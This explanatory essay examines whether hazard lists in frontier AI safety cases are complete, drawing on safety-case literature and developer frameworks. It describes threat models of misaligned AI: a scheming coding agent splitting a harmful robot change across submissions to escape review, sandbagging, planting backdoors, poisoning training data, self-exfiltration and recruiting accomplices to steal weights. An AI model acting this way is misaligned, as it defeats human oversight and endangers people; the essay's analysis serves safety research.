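# Completeness of hazard identification in frontier AI safety cases

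## Safety cases and the lists of hazards they rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company that builds or runs the system normally writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant or release a product. A reviewer checks it, and the decision-makers read it. Nuclear, aviation and railway engineers have used safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to apply them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

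Most safety cases rest on a list of ways the system could cause serious harm. For each one, the team argues that it is impossible or unlikely enough to accept. A careful team can do this well and still be wrong about the system because the list omits the problem that eventually occurs.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system, its setting and the period the case covers. The objectives define "safe enough"; the paper's example for an AI model is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments explain why the evidence, such as test results and expert judgements, shows that the system meets the objectives. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. A report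 that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests is not enough by itself to make a safety case.

Safety cases originated in Britain. The nuclear industry there adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Before that, companies in such industries had mostly assured safety by following design rules, which critics said gave them little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal, and the company works out how to meet it and argues that it has. Offshore oil adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire and the Clapham train crash, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

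Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopted them because they looked sensible, without conclusive evidence of their value. They also accept that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this danger.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence to lay out their reasoning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the risk that people use an AI model for cyberattacks. A claim is a statement about the world, and the top claim in the paper's example is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". That is too broad to test, so the paper splits it into the claims that the model would not make conventional attackers more dangerous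 and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. It keeps breaking claims down until each is small enough for evidence to bear on it. Arguments are the inferences that connect evidence to claims and smaller claims to larger ones.

Sometimes an author replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. For example, nobody can measure what an AI-enabled attack will cost next year, so researchers might instead look up whether any past attack of a new type cost more than a billion dollars in the week after its detection. This substitution is valid only if future attacks will resemble past ones, so the author has to state and defend that assumption. An assumption that justifies a step in the argument like this is called a side-claim or warrant.

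Breaking a claim into parts also requires side-claims, which are easier to miss here. One claim in the cyber example is that the company can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. Even if all three are true, the seven-day claim doesn't follow, because days could pass between one activity and the next. Adding the side-claim that the activities run in sequence with no delay between them makes the seven-day claim follow by elementary logic. It also gives reviewers a specific statement to challenge, since people may not start the shutdown as soon as the revision is finished.

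### Losses, hazards and pathways

A loss is an outcome that the people affected would find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions in its surroundings. A pathway is a sequence of events that leads from the system to a loss.

In the case of a gas hob, for example, serious burns are a loss, and unburned gas in the room is a hazard. The gas hasn't hurt anyone yet, and may never do so if the window is open, but a spark would set off an explosion. One pathway begins when a pot boils over and puts out the flame. Gas keeps flowing, and an hour later someone comes home and switches on the light, which makes a spark. A child who plays with the knobs can start another pathway through the same hazard.

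*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI example using a fictional company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that work next to people and wants an AI coding agent, a model that writes and submits software changes by itself, to produce code for the robots. The losses RobotCorp will not accept are any death, more than one casualty, or damage above ten million dollars. A harmful change in the robots' software is a hazard rather than a loss, because it hurts nobody until a robot runs it close to a worker. In one possible pathway, the agent covertly pursues an aim of its own, which AI researchers call scheming. It weakens a limit on the speed of the robot's arm and spreads the change over several submissions so that no reviewer sees the whole. RobotCorp ships the update, and an arm strikes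 someone.

Hazard identification is the work of drawing up the list of hazards and pathways, before anyone judges how likely they are. Safety engineers do it near the start, straight after deciding what system they are looking at. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the usual order: identify the hazards, assess the risk from each, reduce it, monitor what remains, and only then build the safety argument on top. (Their vocabulary differs a little. They follow an international standard in which a hazard is any potential source of harm and a "hazardous event" is an event that can cause harm, and they note that AI researchers seem to mean much the same by "threat model".)

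### The inference and its missing premise

Stripped down, the reasoning of a list-based safety case goes as follows.

1. These are the hazards of the system.
2. The developer has dealt with each of them.
3. So the system is safe enough.

The argument sounds fine mostly because its opening premise has two readings. It could mean that everything on the developer's list is a hazard, which is easy to establish but not enough to support the conclusion. Or it could mean that the list contains all the hazards, or at least all the major ones. The conclusion might then follow, but this is a much stronger claim, and developers often don't defend it.

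The hob shows why the modest reading is not enough. Suppose the manufacturer lists one hazard, unburned gas, and fits a valve that reliably shuts off the supply whenever the flame goes out. In a badly ventilated kitchen, the hob can still fill the room with carbon monoxide while the flame is burning and the valve is open, as it should be. Unburned gas is a hazard and the manufacturer has dealt with it, but the family is still in danger. The argument that the hob is safe is therefore invalid, because its premises can all be true while its conclusion is false.

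The repair is to write the strong reading out as a premise of its own:

1. Everything on this list is a hazard or pathway of the system.
2. The developer has dealt with each item, and the risks left over add up to an acceptable total.
3. No major hazard or pathway is missing from the list.
4. So the system is safe enough.

The added premise, that no major hazard or pathway is missing, is the completeness claim. It plays the same role as the side-claim about delays in the seven-day example, and a developer likewise has to give reasons to believe it.

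Evidence about the listed hazards is not a reason to think the list is complete. The manufacturer could test its valve ten million times and learn nothing about carbon monoxide. At most, such thorough testing suggests that the company is careful and so may have been careful with its list too. But that is an argument about the company's habits, and someone would have to make it separately.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues took a fragment of their cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is roughly 0.95). The claim that the hazard list is complete adds another factor to the multiplication. Suppose a reviewer has 95% confidence in everything to do with the listed hazards and 70% confidence in the completeness claim. If the two are independent,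 confidence in the whole argument is about two thirds. Even perfect evidence on every listed hazard would raise it only to 70%. The system may still be safe, because an unlisted hazard may never meet the conditions that would turn it into a loss, or a safeguard built for something else may catch it, but the argument would not have shown that the system was safe.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". The company paused access and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. Nobody could have anticipated these failures from good results on the older evaluations, which tested for other things.

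In the RobotCorp case, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues claim that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. They allow half of that, 1 in 20,000, for harms that involve human malice and half for harms that don't. They split the allowance for harm without malice equally between scheming and honest mistakes by the agent, at 1 in 40,000 each. The sums are valid only if every possible harm falls into exactly one branch. The authors state this premise explicitly as a side-claim, with the caveat that nobody has yet tried the sorting rule on pathways with mixed causes.

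Another of their side-claims is "All residual risks identified", where a residual risk is one that remains after safeguards and that the company knowingly accepts. The authors record a doubt about this claim, which is that continued use of the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. They rate the doubt as high severity and say that neither more evidence nor better arguments can remove it. When they compared their case with British government guidance on dangerous insiders, they noticed that they had not considered a related hazard, the agent exerting a malign influence on staff.

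### How safety cases reached frontier AI

In an influential early proposal from 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues defined a safety case as a "structured rationale" for believing that a system will probably do no serious harm in the particular setting where it is deployed. (The definition is given here as Feakins and colleagues quote it.) The proposal also named the usual lines of argument. An inability argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm, even if it tried. A safeguards argument, often called "control" in the literature, is that even if the model is capable enough, measures around it prevent the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but reliably doesn't. Clymer and colleagues added deference, which relies on other AI systems' judgment that the model is safe.

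Each of these arguments rests on a completeness claim. Evaluators who argue from inability have tested only for the harms they thought of, and engineers who argue from safeguards have blocked only the routes they foresaw. Trustworthiness concerns the model's conduct in general, but the evidence for it still comes from situations that somebody thought to set up. Developers are also running out of easy arguments. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues expect that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems. Among safety cases that a customer could build on, they knew of none that argues from a model's good intentions.

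In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues published their own proposal, which includes a sketch of a safety case for an AI model. In the sketch, the list of hazards is a piece of evidence, a "risk identification report" that sets out the method used, the resulting classification of risks and some outside verification. This at least gives a reviewer a document to inspect. But Buhl and colleagues also note that people use these models for open-ended purposes, so it is "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually, and developers may have to write cases for particular applications instead of for general release.

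Researchers also have not settled which losses to start from. Clymer and colleagues focused on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues point out that this excludes harms such as the psychological harm a flattering model might do. They also ask at what point a known fault, such as a model having learned the wrong goal, is added to the list of hazards, and who decides. More broadly, they argue that AI researchers have adopted the safety case but neglected much of the risk management that supports it in other industries, including hazard identification.

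The idea still spread quickly. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and its researchers later wrote templates for inability and control arguments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind brought safety cases into their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks. Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming in 2025. By 2026 Anthropic was issuing risk reports, and an outside organisation, SecureBio, was reviewing the chapter on biosecurity, as the consultant Mark Neely notes in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026). OpenAI was more tentative. In September 2026 it described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, but by November it counted them among its new processes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

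The models that these documents describe keep changing, and the hazards may change with them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines Critical, its upper danger level, as capability that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". A developer that applies this definition cannot simply reuse last year's list of hazards. There is also no agreed method for writing a new list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes the systematic identification of unprecedented events as an unsolved problem, because databases of past incidents are an unrepresentative guide to them.

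## What it means for a list of hazards to be complete

A list of hazards is complete only relative to five choices: the losses that matter, the system boundary (the line analysts draw between the system and its surroundings), the period, the level of detail, and the cut-off for "major". Until analysts make these choices, nobody can check the claim that no major hazard or pathway is missing. Once they have, the list is complete if its items cover every pathway that leads from the system to one of those losses within the period and passes the cut-off, and if no item is broader than the level of detail allows.

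### How a complete list becomes incomplete

Changing any of the five choices can make a complete list incomplete. One of these choices is which losses to consider. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind plans to handle artificial general intelligence, covers only "severe harm", meaning incidents grave enough to significantly harm humanity. A self-driving car crash doesn't qualify, because fatal crashes in ordinary cars happen regularly. But RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker, will not accept a single death. A list that is complete for DeepMind's purposes could therefore omit fatal accidents that RobotCorp needs to include.

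The boundary matters because people connect models to tools and other components. A chatbot that can only send text to a user has few ways to copy itself out of the company's computers. Shah and colleagues note that this would be easier for a misaligned system with network scanning tools, so a hazard list drawn up for the chatbot is too short for an agent built on the same model. They also consider dangerous capabilities that arise only when several components interact. An analyst who draws the boundary around one component at a time would miss these capabilities.

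RobotCorp's safety case covers three months, so its list of hazards could reasonably leave out a pathway that might develop over three years, in which reviewers come to trust the coding agent and read its changes less closely. Completeness also depends on the level of detail required. The single word "misuse" covers every pathway in which a user sets out to do harm, but if each item has to name the attacker, the method and the target, a list with only that word is practically empty.

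People disagree widely about the cut-off. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold at thousands of deaths. An epidemic that killed fifty thousand people would clearly meet their threshold but might not meet Chin's. Shah and colleagues don't specify a threshold because they think society, not Google DeepMind, should set it. They may be right, but until someone sets one, nobody can tell whether a list of severe harms is complete.

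A cut-off can also fail when the analyst applies it to hazards one at a time. Suppose a company leaves out any hazard with less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a loss. A thousand unlisted hazards at half that level add up to a roughly one-in-2,000 chance per year. The list is complete by the company's rule, but the total risk left out may be far more than anyone would accept.

Outsiders sometimes adopt these choices from developers. When Buhl and colleagues sketched their safety case, they followed developers' existing safety frameworks in focusing on catastrophic risks from certain dangerous capabilities. They did not claim that a case with this content would be sufficient.

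### Hazards missed and hazards ruled out

The hob manufacturer missed a hazard when it forgot carbon monoxide. If it had written "this case does not cover carbon monoxide", the hob would have been just as dangerous, but a reader would have known to ask about ventilation.

Shah and colleagues openly leave out several hazards. They exclude mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without realising it, because they expect ordinary safety engineering such as testing to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They also exclude structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault, because addressing these often takes new norms or institutions that one developer can't easily supply. They defer goal drift, in which a model's aims shift as it reasons and learns during use.

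Readers can examine the reasons for an exclusion, and those reasons may stop being true. Shah and colleagues deferred goal drift partly because models seemed poor at picking up new concepts on the spot. As support, they cited ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Leading models now score highly on the original version, though that doesn't show that goals will drift. Another of their reasons, that current architectures can do only a limited amount of step-by-step reasoning, may still hold. But they said that developers should keep watching this capability, and a developer who relies on the exclusion today would need to argue for it again.

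Excluding a hazard from the scope of a safety case also narrows what the case can conclude. If the case covers only misuse and misalignment, it can conclude only that the system is safe enough with respect to those hazards, and decision-makers need to know about that limit.

### Categories and pathways

A list can name every kind of harm and still omit how the harm will happen. Chin examines six risks that the literature commonly discusses: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk, and geopolitical risk. Chin remarks that the literature's coverage and categories seem "fairly subjective". Chin then traces a pathway for each risk. For CBRN weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent such as a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury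 and death.

Chin classes CBRN risk as intentional, meaning that a malicious user gets help from the model. But a well-meaning laboratory could take the same model's advice on an experiment and release a pathogen by accident. That accident would fall under the heading "CBRN" without following the pathway Chin describes. This matters in practice because Chin's suggested measures against intentional harm include checking who the customers are, and the laboratory would pass the check.

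Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intended and whether it comes from a human, an AI or both. The options give 192 combinations. Since most of the dimensions are either-or questions, these combinations come close to covering every possible risk, but someone would still have to identify the specific risks that fall under each one.

### Completeness by partition

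A partition sorts every case into a class, such as "X" or "not X". Every cyberattack either uses a known method or it doesn't, so a developer who has dealt with both classes has dealt with every cyberattack. Partitions are attractive because their completeness follows from logic and requires no research.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use a partition of this kind in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, the source of the cyber example that Barrett and colleagues analysed. Their template sets out an inability argument whose top claim is that the system as a whole is safe. They split this claim by domain into cyber risk, CBRN risk, loss of control and so on. This split needs a side-claim that the developer has identified all major domains, which they expect developers to support with outside assessments or formal hazard analyses. They then split cyber risk into conventional and novel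 attacks.

For conventional attacks, the developer claims that the model gives attackers no "uplift", meaning that it doesn't raise any attacker to a more skilled tier. To show this, the developer draws up risk models, each made of an attacker, a method and a target. There are seven tiers of attacker, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. A target is either critical national infrastructure or a "soft target", defined as anything else, so the two categories cover every target. The list of methods is more open-ended, because Goemans and colleagues name the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, targeted phishing and malware development, and end the list with "etc."

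The developer tests at least the "easiest" combinations, which need the least sophisticated capabilities, but not every combination. In each test, the model searches for a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. The developer reasons that a model that fails these tests is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is sensible if models and people find the same attacks easy, but a model that is bad at basic tasks and very good at an advanced one could fail the tests and still be dangerous.

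There are no tests for novel attacks, because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined. The developer instead offers evidence that it monitors for new attacks, will revise the safety case when one appears, and can take the model offline in an emergency. This branch of the argument covers everything unknown about cyber risk, and it depends on how fast the company can react. Goemans and colleagues themselves acknowledge that harm could outpace monitoring, especially if outsiders have their own copies of the model, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a product down.

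Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, with no argument connecting the two. Such an argument would be hard to make, because the claim is that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", while a good emergency plan shows at most that the company could stop such an attack before the damage became unacceptable.

Goemans and colleagues write that conventional and novel attacks are opposites, so it is "logically true" that the two cover everything and the claim needs no evidence. But their appendix defines a conventional attack as one whose techniques are both well understood and currently observed, and a novel attack as a potential future one that uses speculative AI capabilities for currently unknown methods. An attack that researchers have described in detail but no criminal has yet tried fits neither definition, because its method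 is known but nobody has observed it in use. Defining "novel" as "not conventional" would close this gap, but the untested novel branch would then also contain attacks that the developer could have tested.

Even with the fix, the claim about conventional attacks doesn't cover all of them. An AI system might break into a company on its own initiative using well-known techniques, but the developer has only claimed that the model doesn't uplift human attackers. Or a skilled criminal might use the model to launch a thousand attacks in the time that ten used to take. This doesn't count as uplift, because the criminal hasn't moved up a tier. Goemans and colleagues mention both problems as subjects for future research, but the top-level claim of the cyber argument is still that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, with no exception for either.

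The template also needs completeness claims at lower levels of the argument. For instance, the developer has to claim that deliberate underperformance by the model and insufficient effort by the testers are the only important reasons why a test might understate what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues leave this as an assumption, although no logical argument supports it. They conclude that uncertainty about completeness is "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

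### A category called "everything else"

Anyone can make any list complete by adding the item "everything else". If the hob manufacturer lists "unburned gas" and "everything else", then carbon monoxide is on the list, and so is every other hazard of the hob. This doesn't make the family in the kitchen any safer. The safety argument needs to show both that nothing is missing from the list and that the manufacturer has dealt with each item. Adding "everything else" makes the first trivial but moves the difficulty to the second, because the manufacturer now has to show that it has dealt with everything else.

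Still, people can sometimes deal with a whole class of hazards without knowing what is in it. Turning off the gas supply removes every hazard that depends on a flow of gas, including any that nobody has thought of. It does not stop a glass lid from shattering. "Hazards that need gas" is a useful category because its members share something that a safeguard can act on. "Everything else" is not useful in this way, because its members are grouped only by being left off the rest of the list.

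Novel cyberattacks are easier to address as a category than "everything else" because one measure can apply to all of them. Every attack that concerns the developer uses its model, so taking the model away from attackers would stop them from using it for any attack, however new the method. But this works only if the developer notices in time and controls every copy.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

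Shah and colleagues divide AI risks into four areas. In misuse, a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would. Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues grouped risks that call for similar countermeasures, and they warn that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

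The warning is correct, and gaps are easy to find. Suppose the leaders of an AI company build a model to help them seize power, and it does. This isn't misuse or misalignment, since nobody acted against the developer's intent. It isn't a mistake, and it isn't structural if a change in one leader's behaviour would have stopped it. Or suppose an agent runs a region's water pumps for a year and slowly ruins the groundwater without knowing it. This isn't a mistake, because the harm didn't come from a short sequence of outputs, and it isn't structural, because better controls on that one system would have prevented it. It fits none of the four definitions unless "knowingly" is read very broadly, though Shah and colleagues do use the word broadly. Outside reviewers have also noted gaps between DeepMind's categories, as a later section describes.

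Overlaps are less serious for completeness, because a harm that belongs to two areas is at least on the list. But safeguards designed for each area separately may not be enough to prevent it. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They expect combining countermeasures from both areas to help in such cases, and leave countermeasures designed for combinations to future work. These might be necessary because engineers who work on misuse mostly picture a person seeking help from a model that ought to refuse, whereas in this example the model approaches the person. Engineers who work on misalignment treat the model as an untrusted insider, but they could test their defences thoroughly without ever giving it an outside accomplice.

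Progress in one area may also make another worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think this is avoidable in principle. A developer that wrote a separate argument for each area, assuming the others stay fixed, would miss this effect even if both areas were on its list.

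Comparing classification schemes can reveal hazards that one of them excludes. The first International AI Safety Report has a heading for loss of control. Shah and colleagues would put intentional loss of control, where someone deliberately sets an AI loose, under misuse, and unintentional loss of control, where a system escapes control against everyone's wishes, under misalignment. Passive loss of control, such as people gradually ceding their power to AI systems, is a structural risk, which their plan does not cover. Someone who marked "loss of control" as covered by the plan would therefore be wrong about a large part of that category.

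### Hazard or hazardous event

People also disagree about what kind of thing belongs on the list. Feakins and colleagues discuss goal misspecification, where developers give a system a different goal from the one they meant. They consider it a well-established hazard, but ask when it becomes a hazardous event, their term for an event that can cause harm. They ask whether this happens when the damage reaches billions of dollars or when someone could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or whether goal misspecification is a hazard only in a superintelligent system that is scheming.

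These questions are easier to answer separately. If a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, then a misspecified goal is a hazard from the moment the system has it, and the event occurs when the system acts on that goal. The number of deaths or dollars lost determines only whether the hazard is above the cut-off for a major hazard. Someone has to set that cut-off, which raises Feakins and colleagues' question of who decides.

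Shared definitions have not produced consistent lists so far. Chin defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and so do Feakins and colleagues. Chin classes a model's CBRN capabilities as a hazard, but concedes that the line between hazards and other sources of risk is partly subjective. In their worked example, Feakins and colleagues class them as a hazardous event. Chin's choice fits the definition better, since a model can have a capability for years without anything happening.

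A broadly worded entry could mislead a reviewer who checks one list of hazards against another. Suppose RobotCorp rewards its coding agent for making the robots work faster, and the agent shortens the pause in which an arm checks for people nearby. A list that includes "goal misspecification" covers this in a sense, even if nobody at the company has thought about the pause.

### Known and unknown risks

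Safety researchers often use the Rumsfeld matrix, which sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) applied it in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* to 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They counted a benchmark as a safety benchmark if it served to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and assigned each one to a quadrant according to the risks it could detect.

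| Quadrant | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Risks that people have verified and actively monitor | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Risks that people anticipate but do not yet fully understand | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Documented or theoretical risks that people do not look for in practice | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviours that nobody foresaw and for which no earlier data exist | 2 |

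Known unknowns, such as the novel attacks in the cyber template, are already on the list, at least by name, though nobody can yet say much about them. The hazards missing from an incomplete list are the unknown knowns and the unknown unknowns, and a developer has a much better chance of finding the unknown knowns. If a chemist at the hob company knows about carbon monoxide but nobody on the safety team has asked her, the team could fix its list with one conversation. An attack method that a government keeps secret is also an unknown known for the developer, which is why Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities. In machine learning, Yu and colleagues point to distribution shift, the drop in performance when a model is given data unlike its training data. Researchers have studied it for years but rarely include it in safety tests.

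The 170 benchmarks for known knowns, 81% of the total, mostly use fixed prompts to test for predefined problems such as bias. Those for known unknowns search for new examples of a familiar risk, for instance by automatically generating prompts that might get past a model's refusals. Two benchmarks address unknown unknowns. For one, researchers had a language model write the tests, and the other has several models interact. Such methods have revealed unexpected behaviours, including some that get worse as models get larger and a tendency for models to follow one another.

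These figures count tests, so they don't measure what share of the hazards is unknown. A benchmark also needs something definite to measure, which favours familiar risks, and developers may look for surprises in other ways. But nearly all of the tests start from a risk that somebody had already named, which limits how much good benchmark scores can support a claim of completeness. Yu and colleagues also found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with an explicit statement of the risks involved. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the designers ruled a hazard out or never thought of it.

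## How AI developers draw up and defend their lists

Most frontier AI developers begin with a few risk domains, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and ask staff and outside experts what could go wrong within each. This work is a reason to believe the developer has found the major pathways to harm within those domains. Developers need to justify their choice of domains separately, and they have published much less about that.

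### Fixed domains and expert discussion

Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new (people could not already do the same damage with older tools), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three domains qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own development. Most of the criteria concern how bad the risk is, but measurability does not, since a hazard that nobody can measure may be just as deadly as one with a good benchmark. OpenAI kept some risks that failed a criterion, including models that copy themselves, in a second group of less mature research topics. But a decision-maker who looks only at the tracked domains will mostly see hazards that somebody already knows how to measure.

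Developers also disagree about which domains to include. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework and said it would handle it through other policies, such as its usage rules. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had access to much the same research, so they probably disagreed about what counts as a major risk and which team should handle manipulation.

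Within a domain, developers identify hazards mainly by asking people. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic produced its pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. The analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Working with real deployments exposed constraints that earlier, hypothetical exercises had missed. This is a good reason to include the people who run a system when drawing up its list of hazards, since they know which permissions the model actually has and which logs go unreviewed.

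Expert discussion can also be brief. In 2026 Anthropic began reviewing its most capable models before letting its own staff use them widely. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that this early review is much shorter than a full assessment and has consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. Most or all of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. A hazard that first appears in the finished version would then be missing from the evidence, so somebody in the discussion would have to think of it unprompted.

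Adding people to a discussion helps more when they know things the others don't, as the chemist at the hob company did, than when they have all read the same papers and worked on the same systems. A meeting normally ends when people run out of ideas or time, which is weak evidence that they have found every hazard.

### Scores and legal duties

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. Among other widespread gaps, it found that almost none of the companies searched systematically for unknown risks.

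To score well on that point, a company had to commit to open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour that nobody has specified. Testers in ordinary red teaming try to make a model do a particular harmful thing. Ideally, some of the open-ended testers come from outside the company. The researchers graded written commitments, so a company with a low score may still do this kind of testing. But a reviewer of a safety case also can't give a company credit for a search it hasn't described.

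The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to assess their most powerful models for four named risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They also have to list other risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using sources such as the research literature, incident data and experience with similar models. They then analyse the nature and sources of these risks and decide which ones are systemic, roughly meaning large enough to affect the EU market or society at scale.

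This procedure starts from what people could lose, so it could find a harm outside the familiar domains. That is an improvement on starting from a list of dangerous capabilities. But the Code has no test for when a developer has searched far enough. A company could in principle carry out every step, add nothing to the four named risks, and still comply. Regulators would at least have a record of the search, which they could challenge.

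### The case for a short list

Developers have good reasons to concentrate on a few severe threats. A company can usually correct an ordinary failure after it appears, but it may not get a second chance after a pandemic. Time is also limited, and a team that tries to work on two hundred hazards may deal with none of them properly. Anthropic said in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that it was focusing on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". thezvi, who objects to much of Anthropic's reasoning, agrees that concrete threat models are useful. The danger is that a company picks three and neglects everything else.

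Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, uses the term "orphan risks" for those that companies leave out when they choose their priorities. Maynard grants that the companies are surprisingly diligent in mapping the risks of their technology, but objects to what happens to the risks that don't make the short list. Leaving a risk out may do little harm if another team or institution has taken it on, but if nobody has, the short list has created a gap that no single person decided to create.

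Other policies or teams deal with some of the excluded risks. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it named the policies that would deal with it instead. Anthropic has an economics research team that studies the effects of AI on jobs. These arrangements may or may not be adequate, but a reader can at least identify the policy or team involved.

Honest mistakes are harder to categorize. Anthropic's report of August 2026 covers three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Google DeepMind's plan leaves mistakes to ordinary safety engineering. The RobotCorp case, by contrast, gives honest mistakes as large a share of the allowed risk as scheming. If a coding agent with wide permissions misread an instruction and disabled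 the monitoring of every other agent in the company, the result might be as dangerous as sabotage, but it would fall outside all three of Anthropic's threat models.

A domain can also become narrower while keeping its name. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers severe risks, in 2023. According to the policy's web page, the company revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 to better track the threat it had in mind (Anthropic, 2023). As thezvi reads the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it could substitute for scarce human expertise. That may well be the main route to such a weapon, but a model that helped in another way, such as by coordinating many semi-skilled people, might now fall below the threshold even though biological weapons remain on the list.

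### The pathways in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has made the most explicit completeness claim of any frontier developer, and its wording has become stronger over time. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to identify the "most immediate and relevant" risks from misaligned goals once a model could do enough AI research by itself. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could no longer easily rule out that its models had reached this threshold. It had therefore promised sabotage reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they reached the threshold. Later that month it replaced the policy with a version that requires regular risk reports covering all its deployed models.

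In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) began with general evidence about Opus 4, including tests of its abilities, audits of its behaviour and data from monitoring. The company found this evidence strongly reassuring about pathways in which the model would have to work very reliably and undetected for a long time. It found the evidence less reassuring about other pathways, so it also examined the nine "most salient" ones individually. Bowman calls these nine "representative".

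The "most salient" pathways are the ones that come to mind first, whereas "representative" pathways resemble the rest closely enough that a reader can generalise from them. Neither term implies that the list is complete, and pathways that come to mind easily may not be a fair sample of those that don't.

By August 2026 there were eight pathways, and Anthropic claimed that its threat modelling was sufficient. In plain language, a misaligned model might:

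1. hold back effort across safety research in general, which researchers call sandbagging;
2. undermine particular pieces of safety research;
3. plant backdoors in code to help future misaligned models;
4. poison the training data of future models;
5. copy itself out of the company and operate on its own;
6. keep running inside the company without authorisation;
7. undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers;
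8. undermine decisions within major governments.

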